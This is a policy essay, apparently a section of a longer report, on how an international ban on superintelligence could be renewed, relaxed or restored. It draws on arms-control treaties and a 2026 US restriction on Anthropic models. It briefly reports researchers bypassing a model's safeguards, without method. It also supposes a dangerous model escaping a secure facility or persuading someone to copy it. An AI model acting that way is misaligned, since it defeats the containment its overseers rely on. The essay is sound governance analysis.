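If a body of fifteen members decides by simple majority, it makes no difference whether a ban continues or expires by default, because either side needs eight votes. If decisions require a supermajority of twelve, four members can keep an open-ended ban in place by blocking its removal, or end an expiring ban by blocking its renewal.

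Drafters who want both an end date and a high bar for lifting should make renewal easy. If any five of the fifteen members could renew the ban, it would end only if at least eleven did not vote to renew it. The members would still have to decide every few years whether to keep it.

Finke warns that if developers are confident that the members will not renew an agreement, they will use its last years to prepare. A training cap does not stop a company from buying chips, securing electricity or collecting data. The members might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

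MIRI's draft would make preparation easier in one respect because it keeps existing chips running in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might be able to break the agreement and quickly build superintelligence with those chips. If the members instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Every member could lawfully start a large training run on the day an agreement expired.

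An end date also gives lobbyists a deadline. Under a twelve-vote renewal rule, a company would need to persuade only four governments to let the ban lapse, but twelve to lift an open-ended ban. A government that cares little about the ban could demand trade concessions for its vote.

An expiry date may make states more willing to join a ban. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has found that governments often choose a limited term when they are unsure how an agreement will affect them. A government that would never sign a permanent ban on superintelligence might accept a five-year ban. That is valuable if the alternative is no ban, but much less so if the government would have accepted an open-ended ban that was easier to lift.

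### Three treaties with end dates

The Washington Naval Treaty, New START and the NPT each began with a fixed or minimum term, but with different rules for what came next:

| Agreement | First term | If the members did nothing | Who could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until the end of 1936 | It continued | Any one power, with two years' notice |
| New START | 10 years | It ended | Both parties together, for up to five more years |
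| NPT | 25 years | A conference had to choose the length of an extension | A majority of the parties |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years | It would end | The members together, for two more years or by accepting conditions |

Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in December 1934, so the limits ended at the earliest possible date. (Finke places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than thirteen years old.) The powers used the remaining time to prepare. Japan's navy designed the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, although the treaty limit was 35,000. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

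Even so, the treaty held back battleship construction for well over a decade, and Finke counts it as a relative success. Britain's new ships also stayed close to the old tonnage limit, because Britain, France and the United States had signed a weaker agreement in 1936. Some restraints can outlast an end date if some members are willing to continue them, but Japan, the power the others most needed to restrain, did not sign the 1936 agreement.

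New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. The two governments completed a five-year extension in 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, as Reif and Bugos report in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* (2021). The treaty did not provide for a second extension. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

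Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* reports that an American official, Thomas DiNanno, said extending the treaty would not have been beneficial even if it had been legally possible. He objected that it did not cover China's growing arsenal or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The United States could act on such objections by letting the treaty expire, without having to give notice of withdrawal or claim that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

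A replacement for New START would be much harder to conclude than the 2021 extension, which did not need a vote in the US Senate. In 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020), only six votes more than the required two thirds. Drafters who want an AI ban to have an end date could avoid this problem by allowing unlimited renewals under the original treaty.

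The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to begin talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In late September, its spokesman said the talks should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

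On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that their joint statement set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

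New START failed for other reasons besides its expiry clause. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired, so an open-ended treaty might have collapsed too. But Finke's proposal, like New START, allows a fixed extension and then requires a new agreement. A member could let the AI ban lapse in the hope of a broader one, as the United States did with New START, and then find that the country it wanted to include would not join.

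The NPT is the only one of the three whose members made it permanent. In the 1960s, governments including those of West Germany and Italy were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever, so the treaty's first term was 25 years, starting in 1970. Article X required a conference at the end of that term to extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so the conference could not end it immediately.

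The conference met in New York in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote. More than a hundred of the 178 parties had already backed this outcome, giving its supporters the majority they needed. To win over the others, supporters accepted a stronger review process, a commitment to conclude a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the zone has not been established.

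States without nuclear weapons could bargain in 1995 because the future of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on their votes. They lost that leverage once the treaty's extension was permanent. Members of an AI ban might likewise demand a share of the benefits of permitted AI before agreeing to renew the ban. Unless they could secure those benefits in advance, they would have good reason to renew it for another fixed term rather than permanently.

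The NPT also shows that a treaty with a limited term can become harder to reverse. Article X allowed a simple majority of the parties to make the treaty permanent, but it does not allow a later simple majority to end it. If an AI treaty copied Article X, governments that had signed up for only five years could be bound by a permanent ban, which they could leave on their own only by withdrawing.

### Raising the cap in steps

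Finke expects members to raise a compute cap gradually once the relaxation conditions hold. They could raise it from MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to Aguirre's 10^27 in three tenfold steps or five roughly fourfold ones. At each step, developers would train models up to the new limit, and researchers would test them before the members decided on the next increase. Smaller steps give researchers more chances to notice a problem, provided dangerous abilities do not appear all at once.

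Smaller steps also lengthen the delay caused by a demanding voting rule. In the earlier example, a proposal to lift a ban on a safe technology had a 64.8% chance of getting twelve of fifteen votes. If the members voted once a year, a single decision would take about a year and a half on average, while five successive increases would take nearly eight years. With a simple majority, the five increases would take about five years.

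A treaty could therefore allow small increases by simple majority and require a supermajority for larger ones. It would also have to limit the total increase that simple majorities could approve over several years. Otherwise, members who lacked the votes for one large increase could get the same result through several small ones.

Lowering the cap again is easier than undoing what happened while it was higher. If developers trained a dangerous model under the higher cap, copies of it could remain in use after the cap was lowered. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people use chips as well as how they train new models. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this would require inspectors to detect prohibited uses or confirm that chips run only approved models, and even small clusters might need supervision.

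A sensible precaution would be to keep each new model in a secure facility until researchers had finished testing it. The members could then cancel a step by destroying the model before anyone released it. This would not work if the model could escape or persuade someone to copy it, so the facility would have to be secure against the model as well as thieves.

Governments might also want to restore a ban after it has expired. *The Closing Window* defines preserving this option as keeping the capacity to restrict AI development enough if major governments decide the risks are unacceptable. Barnett and Scher call the legal, technical and institutional machinery needed for this an "Off Switch". They argue that even people who are not worried about losing control of AI should want one, because it would help governments deal with terrorism and international instability.

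An AI treaty could therefore put an end date on the compute cap but not on the registration of chips or the inspection of data centres. If the members let the cap lapse by mistake, they could restore it without having to find all the chips again. Under New START, the legal basis for inspections expired together with the limits on weapons. Permanent inspections would be less attractive than temporary ones to a government that had agreed only to a temporary ban, but they would burden it much less than a permanent cap would.

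### Exemptions and limits on capability

Members could also loosen a ban for particular uses without raising the general cap. Scher and colleagues want explicit exemptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Their proposed agreement also permits medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods in them, perhaps from a published list. Members could relax the rules by adding a method to the list after testing what it makes possible.

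Barnett and Scher also ask whether manufacturers could make chips that run existing models but cannot train new ones, or that accept only authorised tasks. If so, more people could use approved systems without developers gaining more capacity for training. This would bring some of the benefits of AI to people who might otherwise campaign to end the ban.

Exemptions would help hospitals and carmakers most, and companies that wanted to build superintelligence would lose allies. But every successful application would give the next applicant a precedent, and it can be hard to tell a specialised model from a general one. A system for designing drugs might need to read scientific papers, write code and plan experiments, which are also skills an AI researcher needs.

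Limits could instead apply to what a system can do. Finke's examples include systems that can copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and systems that can perform a large share of today's intellectual work. Finke suggests that such limits might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would address the danger directly rather than use computation as a proxy for it. AI companies already have safety policies based on similar thresholds, and Finke encourages them to develop their conditions for releasing a model into ones that a treaty could use.

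Members would still need a rule for when to lift a ban on superintelligence, because a limit on capability forbids a safe system with the same abilities as a dangerous one. Finke also acknowledges that nobody has defined capability levels that developers could not get around, and that governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to prohibit.

Timing is also a problem because researchers can measure a system's abilities only after training it. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before dangerous systems exist, but they note that the field has no reliable way to predict when such systems will appear. A compute cap is a cruder limit, but inspectors can apply it before a training run begins. A treaty could cap computation and require capability tests each time before raising the cap.

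### A restriction that lasted eighteen days

The US government imposed and lifted a small restriction of this kind in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of an AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not immediately verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

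The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, and other public models could find the same flaws. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted the process to be clear and set out in law.

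Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

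*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the return of the models as sequenced and conditioned on evidence. However, nobody had announced the condition when the restriction began, and the government obtained more than the filter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick also cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The government could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

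The episode is poor evidence of how governments would lift an international ban. The order was a licence requirement in a letter to one company, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A single government could impose and relax it without a vote or a rival's consent. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, and it could test the repair on a model it had already built. If the filter had failed, the government could have restricted the model again. Members of a ban on superintelligence would have to judge a system that nobody had built, and might be unable to correct a mistake.

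Two features of the order could still be useful in a treaty: returning the more dangerous version to selected users first, and keeping the power to restore the restrictions. Existing rules for stopping AI systems give little guidance on such matters. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains when it may restart.
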